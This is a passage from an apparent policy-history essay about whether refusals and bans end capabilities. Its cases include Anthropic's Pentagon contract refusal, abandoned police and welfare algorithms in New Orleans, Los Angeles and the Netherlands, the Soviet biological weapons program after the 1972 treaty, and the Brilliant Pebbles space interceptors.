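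The terms of use became looser. Until 2026, the only frontier model in the Maven Smart System came with two written prohibitions, while the agreements of May 2026 are for "lawful operational use". Anthropic's refusal did not cause this change. In January, Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, so the prohibitions would also have disappeared if Anthropic had signed. By refusing, Anthropic avoided agreeing to those terms but did not restrain the military.

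The public learned a great deal from both refusals. The Google protest drew attention to a project few people had heard of. Anthropic's lawsuit revealed the contract's limits, the negotiating emails and the company's inability to monitor its own model on Pentagon systems. The Pentagon rarely volunteers such details. When DefenseScoop asked about the military's use of the Maven Smart System in 2026, a spokesperson declined to comment, citing operational security.

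### Is refusal futile?

There is a strong case that a supplier's refusal is futile as a way to stop the capability. Palantir replaced Google, other AI companies replaced Anthropic, and Maven kept growing. Refusal may also leave the work with suppliers who care less about its risks. Supporters of the government add that companies should not have such a veto. Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

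There is also some evidence that refusals set norms. Google's refusal kept one of the world's best AI companies out of weapons work for more than six years. The Google protest was probably one reason the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. Anthropic's stand prompted the Pentagon to say publicly that it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement, a statement critics can quote if it changes course. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, as did former judges and military leaders, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

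But these norms had little force on their own. Google deleted its ban, Hegseth dismissed earlier thinking about responsible AI as "Utopian Idealism" in his January memo, and Parnell's statement is not binding. The norms could have lasted only if Congress had written them into law or if enough suppliers had insisted on the same terms. Congress passed no law against autonomous weapons during the delay that Google's refusal caused.

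A joint refusal would have had a much better chance of working in early 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model in the Maven Smart System and the Pentagon needed months to install another. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all demanded Anthropic's two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel a company to cooperate. A joint refusal is less likely to work now. Michael promised that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model", and with several suppliers already on classified networks, the Pentagon can more easily replace the next company that refuses.

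## Government algorithms and police tools that were withdrawn

The Pentagon kept Maven running after Google left because it could find another supplier. When a police department or welfare office gives up a tool, the supplier usually keeps the code and continues looking for customers. Three groups of researchers have collected such cases, mostly to find out why organizations abandon these systems.

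### Three surveys of abandoned systems

The Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, looked for automated decision systems (software that makes decisions or helps officials make them) that governments had paused or cancelled. The lab asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand et al., 2022) lists the 61 systems it found in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers then studied 12 cases in detail, interviewing 23 people.

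More than half of the 61 cases were in policing and law. Agencies dropped 31 of the systems after putting them into use. The researchers classed another 18 cases as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Redden and colleagues warn that police in some of those places may already have tried the technology through an outside supplier, such as Clearview AI.

The most common factor in these decisions was doubt inside government about whether the system worked. Chappidi and Singh found a very different pattern in AI systems abandoned by companies and governments, and their results depended heavily on the source of the cases. They took 91 cases from a public database of AI incidents and 17 from a survey of people who build or manage AI systems. In 12 of the survey cases the organization had abandoned the system, and in the other five it had continued although the respondent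 thought it should have stopped.

| Factor in the decision | Redden and colleagues, 61 public systems | Chappidi and Singh, 91 incidents | Chappidi and Singh, 17 survey cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performance or technical difficulty | 31 | 23 | 14 |
| Ethical concerns | 13 | 81 | 3 |
| Protest or other outside feedback | 26 | 45 | 8 |
| Legal action or legal concerns | 19 | 37 | 1 |
| Lack of money, staff or other resources | Not counted | 4 | 9 |

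The categories match only roughly. The 13 in the first column, for example, are cases in which officials themselves worried about privacy, fairness or discrimination. Some of the incident counts also differ slightly between the paper's text and its tables. Neither problem is large enough to explain the contrast between 81 of 91 and 3 of 17. People report an AI system to an incident database because it has harmed someone or caused a controversy, so ethical concerns are almost bound to appear there. The survey also included projects that failed before anyone outside had heard of them.

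These counts don't measure how often ethics or protest was decisive, because most cases had several causes. In the survey, ethical concerns were a reason for abandoning three of the 12 projects, but never the only reason, while technical difficulties were a reason for abandoning 11. Public explanations don't establish what was decisive either. Critics said Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, produced misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

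Protest seems to affect how quickly a decision comes. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which had led at least one organization to give the system up. It divides a typical campaign into six stages. Critics learn that a system exists or does harm (discovery), gather evidence (diagnosis) and publicize it (dissemination). The owners respond (dialogue), decide whether to repair or abandon the system (decision), and then deal with what it leaves behind (death). The stages can repeat or come in a different order.

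Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted which children were at risk of abuse when the Associated Press published a critical story about it. Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the fight against Total Information Awareness, asked the state agency about racial bias, and it dropped the tool two weeks after the story. Court cases took much longer. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before the state settled a dispute over an algorithm that had cut home care budgets.

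The researchers studied what replaced the systems much less. Redden and colleagues considered what might happen next in their 12 detailed cases but did not count replacements across all 61. Johnson and colleagues describe several products that reappeared elsewhere but do not estimate how common this is. They also count a product as abandoned if just one customer dropped it, even if dozens still used it. Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that their owners had brought back, which removed some of the cases needed to measure survival. They mention several reinstated or modified systems, including HireVue's software for screening job applicants, which lost its facial analysis but stayed in use.

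The surveys therefore can't show how many capabilities ended, or whether cancellations caused by protest last longer than those caused by poorly performing software.

Some systems clearly did end. In 2020 British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. After a court struck down Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care, officials had to find another way to assess people's needs, such as training human assessors. In both cases the government still had to do the work, but people could do it and had done it before. It is harder for people to take over the job of searching thousands of video feeds for a wanted face.

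### New Orleans and its private cameras

In February 2012 Mayor Mitch Landrieu of New Orleans signed an agreement giving the city free use of Palantir software. Type Investigations (2018) revealed that the police used it to look for connections between people in police records, jail phone calls and social media posts. Analysts used these connections to list about 3,900 people at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. The police then chose people from such lists for a program that offered job training and other help, but threatened them with full prosecution if they offended again.

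Palantir gave New Orleans its software for free, so the agreement never went through public procurement. Jason Williams, then president of the city council, had not heard of it until reporters asked him. Palantir got access to city data to train its forecasting software and used its work there to market its services to another police agency.

Two weeks after the investigation appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement. The city stopped using Palantir's software that year, but The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reported that other city programs had similar abilities, including Motorola's CommandCentral Predictive and the next mayor's program for identifying high-risk residents. The city was still trying to predict who might be involved in violence, whether these programs replaced Palantir's software or were already in place.

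The council tried to go further in December 2020, when it voted six to one to ban predictive policing, facial recognition, devices that imitate cell towers to intercept phone data, and software that tracks people by traits such as clothing. A month earlier, The Lens had reported that the police were using facial recognition despite years of denials. The department had no facial recognition software of its own, but detectives could send photographs to the Louisiana State Police or the FBI for a search. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he "had no idea we even had access to this".

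The council therefore knew about the third-party route before it voted, and the ordinance prohibited city staff from using a banned technology or any information derived from it. The ordinance made an exception for evidence from facial recognition or tracking software if no city official had requested the evidence or known that someone was producing it.

New Orleans's ban on facial recognition lasted about a year and a half. In July 2022, during a rise in violent crime, the city council voted 4–2 to let police use the technology to investigate violent crimes, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022). An earlier draft would also have loosened the rules on the other banned technologies, but Police1 reported that the final version kept the bans on predictive policing and characteristic tracking.

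The new rules required detectives to send a still image to a state center in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The police also had to report these searches to the council. Investigators complained that the process was slow and often found nobody. According to city records, these searches helped in only one case leading to an arrest between October 2022 and the spring of 2025.

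By then, officers had a much faster alternative. Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, had access to about 5,000 cameras, many of them on bars, shops and homes. In early 2023, it added cameras that could recognize a face from about 700 feet away. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that more than 200 of these cameras were scanning the streets for people on Lagarde's watch list. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

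Project NOLA claimed that the cameras had played a part in at least 34 arrests. Nobody can verify that number, but the Post confirmed dozens of arrests from police reports, court records and the group's own social media posts. At least four of those arrested faced only nonviolent charges. None of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council. Most of the detailed police reports the newspaper obtained did not mention facial recognition, which made it hard for defendants to learn of a match and challenge it.

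Williams, who had helped draft the 2020 ban and was now the district attorney, argued that a call from Lagarde was no different from a call from a neighbor who had seen a crime through the window. The comparison is fair for a tip nobody requested, but it doesn't fit a 2024 case in which a detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde pictures and asked for help finding the thief. Lagarde searched old footage for the suspect's clothing, found a clearer view of his face and identified him. After the police obtained a warrant, Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and a few days later a camera detected him in the French Quarter. The clothing search also looks like the characteristic tracking that the council had never made legal again.

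Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to turn off the automated alerts on April 8, 2025, two months after the Post began requesting records about them. The cameras kept scanning and sent their alerts to Lagarde's staff, who passed the locations of wanted people on to the police by phone, text or email.

The council could then have openly approved the arrangement through a proposed ordinance authorizing continued use of Project NOLA's live system (Agaro, 2025), but the ordinance didn't pass. The council also didn't stop the information sharing. In December 2025, Lagarde was still sending the police what he called "unsolicited" tips, according to WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*.

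Officers plainly solicited some of the contact. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, drew on emails a privacy researcher obtained through records requests, which show officers still sending Lagarde photographs in November 2025, seven months after the pause. That month Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". When the researcher complained, the department said sending such requests did not count as using facial recognition.

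The emails stop in November 2025. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, infers that the practice was continuing in April 2026, which is reasonable but unproven. In August, Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* described the camera network as still operating and growing. *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that on August 31 the city declined to apply for a federal policing grant that came with demands to help with deportations. The decision ruled out one source of money for new surveillance tools but did not affect cameras that the city had never paid for.

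### Los Angeles after PredPol

Los Angeles police used two prediction programs. PredPol, made by a California company of the same name, forecast where crimes were likely to happen. LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) also singled out people for officers to watch. Redden and colleagues date PredPol from 2009 to 2020 and LASER from 2011 to 2018.

Type Investigations described a 2016 study that reconstructed PredPol's algorithm and found that it reproduced bias against heavily policed communities of color. Past crime data also turned out to be a poor guide to future crime. Activists had campaigned against the software for years, and the police department's inspector general had reviewed its use. But when the chief ended the contract in April 2020, he cited the pandemic's effect on the budget, so the deciding factor is unclear even in this well-documented case.

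The department called its next effort Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. According to the headline of a 2021 Guardian article that Johnson and colleagues cite, the new effort shared many of the old programs' flaws. It was a policing strategy rather than a copy of PredPol's software, but the department continued to use crime data to decide where officers should go.

Ending PredPol did not by itself affect the Los Angeles Police Department's other suppliers. In 2018, for example, the department was using Palantir for data analysis under an arrangement made through the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a separate charity.

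PredPol's software remained in use after the company lost its best-known customer. The company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". Palo Alto had also dropped the product, but public records requests showed that the company had contracts with dozens of American cities, many previously undisclosed. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, acquired Geolitica's intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SoundThinking still maintained versions of the algorithms.

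This is good evidence that the tool moved to a new owner, but not that Los Angeles started using it again. Other cities might still use PredPol's forecasts even though Los Angeles stopped.

### SyRI and the Dutch data-sharing law

SyRI, or System Risk Indication, was a system the Dutch government introduced in 2014 to find welfare fraud. It combined different agencies' records on the same person, such as benefits, tax and housing records, and flagged some people for investigation. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal.

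Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of low-income residents, and that the government paid €30,000 to each family falsely accused by an algorithm. They seem to have confused SyRI with a separate scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused parents of cheating on childcare benefits. The judges in the SyRI case objected that outsiders could not check how the system worked and that the law gave people too little protection. Their decision did not depend on how many people the system had wrongly flagged.

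The court also accepted that the state could use new ways of analyzing data to fight fraud. Its ruling therefore ended SyRI but did not rule out the technique in general, and parliament could still pass another law with stronger safeguards.

The law that critics most often compare with SyRI is the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which opponents called "Super SyRI". It allows certain partnerships of public bodies, sometimes with private companies such as banks, to pool personal data and analyze it together. The lower house approved it in December 2020, ten months after the SyRI ruling. The Senate approved it in 2024, and it took effect in 2025.

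The nickname is only partly fair. The government published a draft of the law in 2018, before the ruling, so it didn't devise the law to get around it. The partnerships deal mainly with organized crime, financial crime and people with serious care or safety problems, not with welfare fraud in general. Still, the law gave Dutch agencies broader permission to combine records than the permission a court had taken away a few years earlier.

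The act doesn't establish that SyRI came back. That would take a partnership that screened ordinary benefit claimants in the same way.

### How far the local bans reached

Like police in New Orleans, officers in Austin and San Francisco got around limits on facial recognition by asking someone else to use it. Both cities had banned the technology, but officers secretly asked neighboring police forces to run searches for them, according to the Post. A city council controls only its own employees, so a nearby department that is allowed to use the software can still do the search in minutes.

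These cases do not show that most bans fail, because the public mostly hears about a ban when someone breaks it. Four states and at least 19 cities in other states forbid their police to use live facial recognition, and nobody has checked compliance across all of them. Johnson and colleagues found a weakness that the laws share. Every relevant policy in their sample banned the use of a technology but not its development, so a company that lost one city as a customer could keep improving the product and selling it to others.

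The New Orleans rules gave Kirkpatrick grounds to stop the automatic alerts to officers and gave outsiders a legal standard to hold the department to. But they applied most strictly to the slow official search, while a private group was offering a quicker one with no trained second examiner and no reports to the council. Officers who wanted to catch a suspect therefore had a strong incentive to use the private system.

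Kirkpatrick wants the city to run a live system under its own rules, such as a ban on identifying people at protests. "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise," she told NPR in the story that WBHM carried. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said the idea had stalled because people feared that federal or state authorities would take over a city system, especially for immigration enforcement. That fear is reasonable, but Lagarde said the privately owned Project NOLA was already running searches for federal and state police.

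A city-run system would at least put the watch list under public control, whereas Lagarde now decides who goes on it. But it would also make permanent a capability most American police departments have avoided. Given how the New Orleans police treated the existing rules, a promise to limit its use deserves some skepticism.

American police once gave up live facial recognition without being banned from using it. Tampa tried it in a busy nightlife district in 2001. Police logs obtained by the ACLU showed many errors and not one correct identification from the police database, and the department admitted it had stopped using the software months earlier. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar technology but never switched it on, according to Stanley, because they realized how much opposition it would cause. Apart from a few small experiments, American cities avoided it for two decades. Then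 a New Orleans woman left Project NOLA $87,000, which Lagarde spent on facial recognition cameras without having to ask the council.

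## Biological weapons after the 1969 renunciation and the 1972 treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, was far more ambitious than the city bans on facial recognition, which could bind only city employees. Its members may not possess any weapon that spreads disease or uses toxins (poisons that living things produce). The Soviet Union signed it while just starting to build the largest biological weapons program in history. The United States, which also signed, had already closed its program, and the only forbidden material known to have survived was a small store of toxin at the CIA.

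### The American renunciation

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defense. A six-month review by the National Security Council had concluded that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage. The council's written order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), went to the CIA director as well as the Secretary of Defense, so the agency could not later claim that it applied only to the Army.

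The announcement left unclear whether the ban covered toxins. Toxins are poisons, not living organisms, so officials could have treated them as chemical weapons. The White House extended the ban to toxins on February 14, 1970, and a second memorandum to the same officials followed six days later.

The US government destroyed its biological weapons stocks between 1970 and 1972 in front of American and foreign journalists (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). It also began turning former weapons laboratories over to the National Cancer Institute. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the laboratories with three colleagues and complained that the visit was superficial. A reporter for *Science* noted that the conversion had barely begun and that the building looked much as the Army had left it.

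Nixon's decision removed the weapons, the plants and the permission to use them. Some of the knowledge remained because defensive research continued, but the United States would have needed time and a new political decision to rebuild its weapons and plants.

### The toxin in the CIA storeroom

Since 1952, the CIA had paid a small division of the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to develop and store biological agents for secret operations. By 1970, the project did little more than maintain a stockpile. Two days after the White House banned toxins, Nathan Gordon, who ran the CIA's chemistry branch, dictated a draft memo titled "Contingency Plan for Stockpile of Biological Warfare Agents". The title suggests that his staff were considering alternatives to destroying the stockpile.

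William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, testified that the branch chief then moved about 11 grams of shellfish toxin from Fort Detrick to a CIA laboratory (Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations, *Intelligence Activities*, 1976). By Colby's account, the branch chief discussed the move with the officer in charge of the project but made the decision himself. The branch chief said the toxin had been so expensive and difficult to isolate that destroying it made no sense. Neither man told anyone else, including their immediate superior. When the branch chief's boss later told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, he passed on the order but left out the toxin, which was no longer there.

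The toxin stayed in a vault about 8 by 10 feet for five years. Secrecy inside the agency helped protect it, because only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared for the project, and they kept few records. In 1973 the agency tried to list all its questionable activities and missed this one. Colby kept asking, and in April 1975 an officer told managers about the Fort Detrick project. The managers found no CIA record that the Army had destroyed the stockpile, so they searched the agency's own laboratories. On May 20, two months after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, they found the toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom.

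The CIA immediately told the White House and the heads of its oversight committees in Congress. In September, Senator Frank Church's committee on intelligence abuses devoted its first public hearing to the case.

Richard Helms, who had been CIA director in 1970, called the episode "an aberration", according to Time's *Intelligence of Dart Guns and Poisons*. He was probably right about its scale. Colby testified that the agency had never had the facilities to produce such toxins, so it had kept leftover material rather than a working program. But only two middle-ranking officers had kept the stockpile, even though Helms and his deputy had both clearly ordered the agency to get rid of it.

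### Why the treaty had no inspections

Britain proposed the treaty, and its draft banned research and provided for on-site verification. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. Soviet governments had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. The United States had little reason to insist on inspections, because it had already given up the weapons. A treaty without inspections would not require it to give up anything more and might restrain other countries.

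A member of the 1972 treaty that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the United States and Russia can each veto any action there, as the Soviet Union could before 1991.

Inspections would have been difficult in any case. The treaty lets countries work on dangerous microbes for medicine or defense, so legal and illegal laboratories can employ the same kinds of scientists, use much of the same equipment, and may differ mainly in purpose. Unlike a missile interceptor in orbit, a biological weapon also requires no large hardware that other countries can observe from a distance.

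The treaty still has no inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and visits, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American business and defense secrets. Members meet in Geneva for three days a year (schedule quoted in BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). They also exchange reports on their laboratories, but nobody can force them to. A Russian think tank counted five NATO members that did not file a report in 2026 (Russian International Affairs Council, *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*).

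The lack of inspections also makes false accusations hard to settle. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* calls the accusation a debunked conspiracy theory and the only formal complaint in the treaty's history. The Security Council declined to investigate. In June 2026 the Russian military claimed that newly declassified American documents supported the accusation, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). It pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied dangerous pathogens. Public health laboratories everywhere study such pathogens, so the map is not evidence of weapons.

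### The Soviet expansion behind Biopreparat

The Soviet program had existed since 1928, but by the late 1960s it was producing so little that military commanders considered ending it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in it. Many of them thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary.

Zilinskas credits two men with saving the program, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov. Ovchinnikov advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. He knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and wanted money to catch up in genetic engineering. Colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the program's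 most influential backer. Smirnov, who had overseen the program since the 1950s, supplied the military support.

Leitenberg says Soviet leaders approved the program's expansion at the end of 1971, while Zilinskas says they did so between 1969 and 1971. Either way, they approved it before their diplomats signed the treaty in April 1972.

The Soviet Union set up an organization called Biopreparat to run much of its biological weapons work. It looked like a civilian body but answered to a military directorate. The country already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, which gave Biopreparat a believable purpose. In 1974 a government edict promoted biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry, which gave civilian institutes an ordinary reason to do similar research.

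The whole program eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defense, agriculture and health. At least seven of these sites were plants that were kept ready to start production if a major war seemed likely. Between 1,000 and 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

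Soviet officials classified the program more strictly than nuclear weapons because the treaty had made it illegal. Its scientists knew about their own research but not the war plans. Even within the military's General Staff, probably only a few people knew that the expansion was being considered.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The city had a military biological laboratory, and the US government suspected a leak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. People sometimes catch anthrax that way, and foreign governments could not disprove the story because they had no right to inspect. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated it to scientists in the United States, some of whom found it plausible.

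President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the meat story plausible, then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the military laboratory.

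The official explanation had lasted 13 years, even though the accident had killed dozens of people in a large city. Western governments suspected a violation from the beginning but did not know how big the program was.

### Defectors and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, gave the first detailed account of the Soviet program after defecting to Britain in 1989. He revealed that it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

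In March 1990 the two governments privately asked the Soviet Union to shut the program down, and over the next year and a half they raised the subject as many as 15 more times. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the program existed, but Politburo documents obtained in 2006 show that he knew about it. They also show that as early as 1986 Soviet leaders discussed destroying the weapons stocks while keeping everything else. The destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

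Yeltsin admitted the program in early 1992, under American pressure. On April 11 he ordered an end to offensive research and the closure of test sites, according to the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*. He had promised to dismiss the military officials who had run the program and had advised him to continue it, but he left them in place. Another senior Biopreparat scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov (Ken Alibek), defected that year. In September the United States and Britain said the work was still going on. Russia then signed a joint statement with them, promising access to its military biological laboratories.

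The promised inspections of those laboratories never took place. Russian negotiators stalled from 1993 until 1996, when the talks ended. Leitenberg writes that Yeltsin lost interest well before then, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton.

Western governments had much more success where they offered money. American and European aid helped Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry's sites convert to civilian work, and the visitors who came with the aid could see what the laboratories were doing. Leitenberg considers the research at these sites since then legitimate. More than half of Biopreparat's scientists left after 1991, many for laboratories in the West, yet he found almost no sign that the program's weapons had spread to other countries. The three main military laboratories took no part in the aid programs and remain closed to outsiders.

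| Secret | Started | Exposed | What broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin kept by the CIA | Early 1970 | May 1975, after five years | An employee's tip and a search |
| Soviet program under the treaty | April 1972 | To Western governments in 1989, after 17 years; to the public in 1992 | A defector, then Yeltsin's admission |
| Cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak | April 1979 | 1992, after 13 years | Yeltsin's admission, then fieldwork |

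### What the United States now says about Russia

In its yearly report on whether countries keep their arms control agreements, the US State Department charged in 2005 that Russia "continues to maintain an offensive" biological weapons program, according to the Arms Control Association. Its reasons included Russia's refusal to provide information and the former weapons officials still in influential positions. Russia replied the next day that it strictly observed the treaty, RFE/RL reported. By 2014, Leitenberg described the yearly reports only as questioning Russia's compliance.

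In April 2021, the State Department returned to its firmer charge that Russia was violating the 1972 treaty, in a finding quoted by NDU Press (2023). It found Russia in violation again in April 2025, with a program that had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one, according to The Washington Times (2025).

The public evidence for this is circumstantial. Staff staying in the same jobs and foreigners being kept out would fit a weapons program, but also a defensive one in a secretive country. The classified evidence may be stronger. Zilinskas thinks the military laboratories probably still hold the old cultures and that the instructions are in government archives, but he accepts that outsiders cannot know whether anyone is using them. Russia has therefore probably kept much of what it would need for a weapons program.

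Russia's statements have added to the suspicion. Since Vladimir Putin took power at the end of 1999, officials have withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and said the Soviet program was purely defensive. In a 2012 essay, Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in the more distant future. On its own, that sentence is a forecast, but his defense minister then promised to carry out the tasks in the essay, including work on weapons that use new physical principles. Leitenberg noted two years later that nobody had clarified or withdrawn the remark.

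In October 2026 an employee of a Russian plague research institute died, and officials gave conflicting accounts of the death, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Scientists also study plague to control it, so a death at such an institute is not a sign of weapons work. The State Department formally asked Moscow for more information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026), but it had no right under the treaty to send anyone to investigate.

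### Why one program ended and the other grew

The treaty ended neither program, since the United States had already stopped and the Soviet Union ignored it. But it probably made an American revival less likely, because a later president would have had to break the treaty or withdraw from it. In 1990 Congress also made it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons.

The low military value of the weapons explains the American decision better than the Soviet one. American officials had nuclear weapons and saw no need for biological ones. Many Soviet generals agreed, and the weapons the Soviet Union later built could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska. Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China. War with China was a real fear after the border fighting of 1969, and many of the scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed named China as the likely target,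 although none of them had the clearance to know. Still, the program nearly closed in the late 1960s and recovered only after it found determined sponsors. On a much smaller scale, the American data mining tools that survived were also those that some agency wanted.

At mandatory briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, also told everyone in the secret laboratories that the United States was cheating by continuing its weapons work. The Americans had encouraged this belief themselves. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that the United States still had a secret program. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

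Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that this deception "may have led to" a large expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if the deception enlarged one part of a program that Soviet leaders wanted anyway. Soviet intelligence never found an American program in the two decades after 1971, but the Soviet program continued. The belief that the Americans were cheating therefore helped recruit support for the program but does less to explain why it lasted.

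The difference in openness between the two countries best explains how long each secret survived. An American program with dozens of sites would have needed money from Congress every year and thousands of employees, any of whom could talk to a reporter or a senator. A single vault could escape attention for five years, but an employee could still report the project to his managers, and the Senate could hold hearings. Brezhnev left military programs to the defense ministry, and no Soviet legislature or newspaper could challenge them. Pasechnik had to leave the country before he could safely tell anyone.

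## Space-based missile interceptors, cancelled in 1993 and revived in 2025

In 1993, the United States cancelled Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put thousands of small missile interceptors into orbit. There is no public evidence that the work continued in secret. The Pentagon openly tried to revive the idea in the 2000s, but Congress refused to fund a test version. Large-scale funding came only in 2025, and the system still did not exist in late 2026.

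### Thousands of interceptors in orbit

A long-range missile is easiest to find while its engines are burning, during the first three to five minutes of flight. It then releases its warheads, often with decoys. An interceptor in low orbit might reach the missile before then, but only if it is passing nearby at the right moment. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004), a history by the Missile Defense Agency's historian, describes a 1960 Pentagon study that had already recognized this problem. According to the study, the defense would need many thousands of interceptors, with only a few in position at any time.

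President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars", first planned large satellites that would each hold about ten interceptors. These satellites would have been expensive, and a single Soviet weapon could have destroyed all ten interceptors on one. In the late 1980s Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed orbiting the interceptors separately. Each would have its own sensors and computer and would destroy a missile by colliding with it. Once a person had authorized an attack, the interceptors would allocate targets among themselves.

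Wood thought about 7,000 would be enough and hoped that mass production would bring the price down to $100,000 each, or $700 million in all. Henry Cooper, who ran the Strategic Defense Initiative from 1990, later put the expected cost of 1,000 interceptors at $11 billion. That included launching them, operating them for 20 years and replacing each one once, or $5.5 million for each of the 2,000 interceptors built.

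### How far testing got

Several expert reviews in 1989 found no fundamental flaw in the concept. But JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, warned of "serious countermeasures threats" and doubted that commercial parts would survive nearby nuclear explosions.

The flight tests went badly, though the interceptor did not cause the failures. In August 1990 an explosive bolt on the rocket fired too early, and the team lost the test data 81 seconds into the flight. In October 1992 another rocket broke up, and safety officers destroyed it. The first test was meant to track a burning rocket motor and the second to bring the interceptor within ten meters of a target, so neither would have attempted a collision. A hover test of an early prototype in April 1992 met nearly all its objectives, according to the Air Force history *Ballistic Missile Defense*.

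The interceptors were also much too slow. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, found that the technology of 1987 could have added only about 1 kilometer per second to an interceptor's speed, while supporters' calculations assumed 6 and the failed 1992 test was designed for 2. The government estimated how well the system would work using computer simulations of 40 attacks, which GAO criticized in 1992 for relying on unproven assumptions.

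### Why the program ended

The program's main legal obstacle was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to develop, test or deploy space-based missile defenses. In 1991 Congress called for "robust funding" of research on Brilliant Pebbles but left the program out of the first missile defense system it wanted built.

At a hearing in April 1992, Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, accused Cooper of ignoring those priorities. Cooper's office planned to spend $2.6 billion on Brilliant Pebbles, which could not be ready by the 1996 target for the first system. Congress then cut the yearly budget for space-based interceptors from $465 million to $300 million. The collapse of the Soviet Union had also removed the threat Wood had designed the system to counter, although Cooper wanted to use it against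 smaller attacks.

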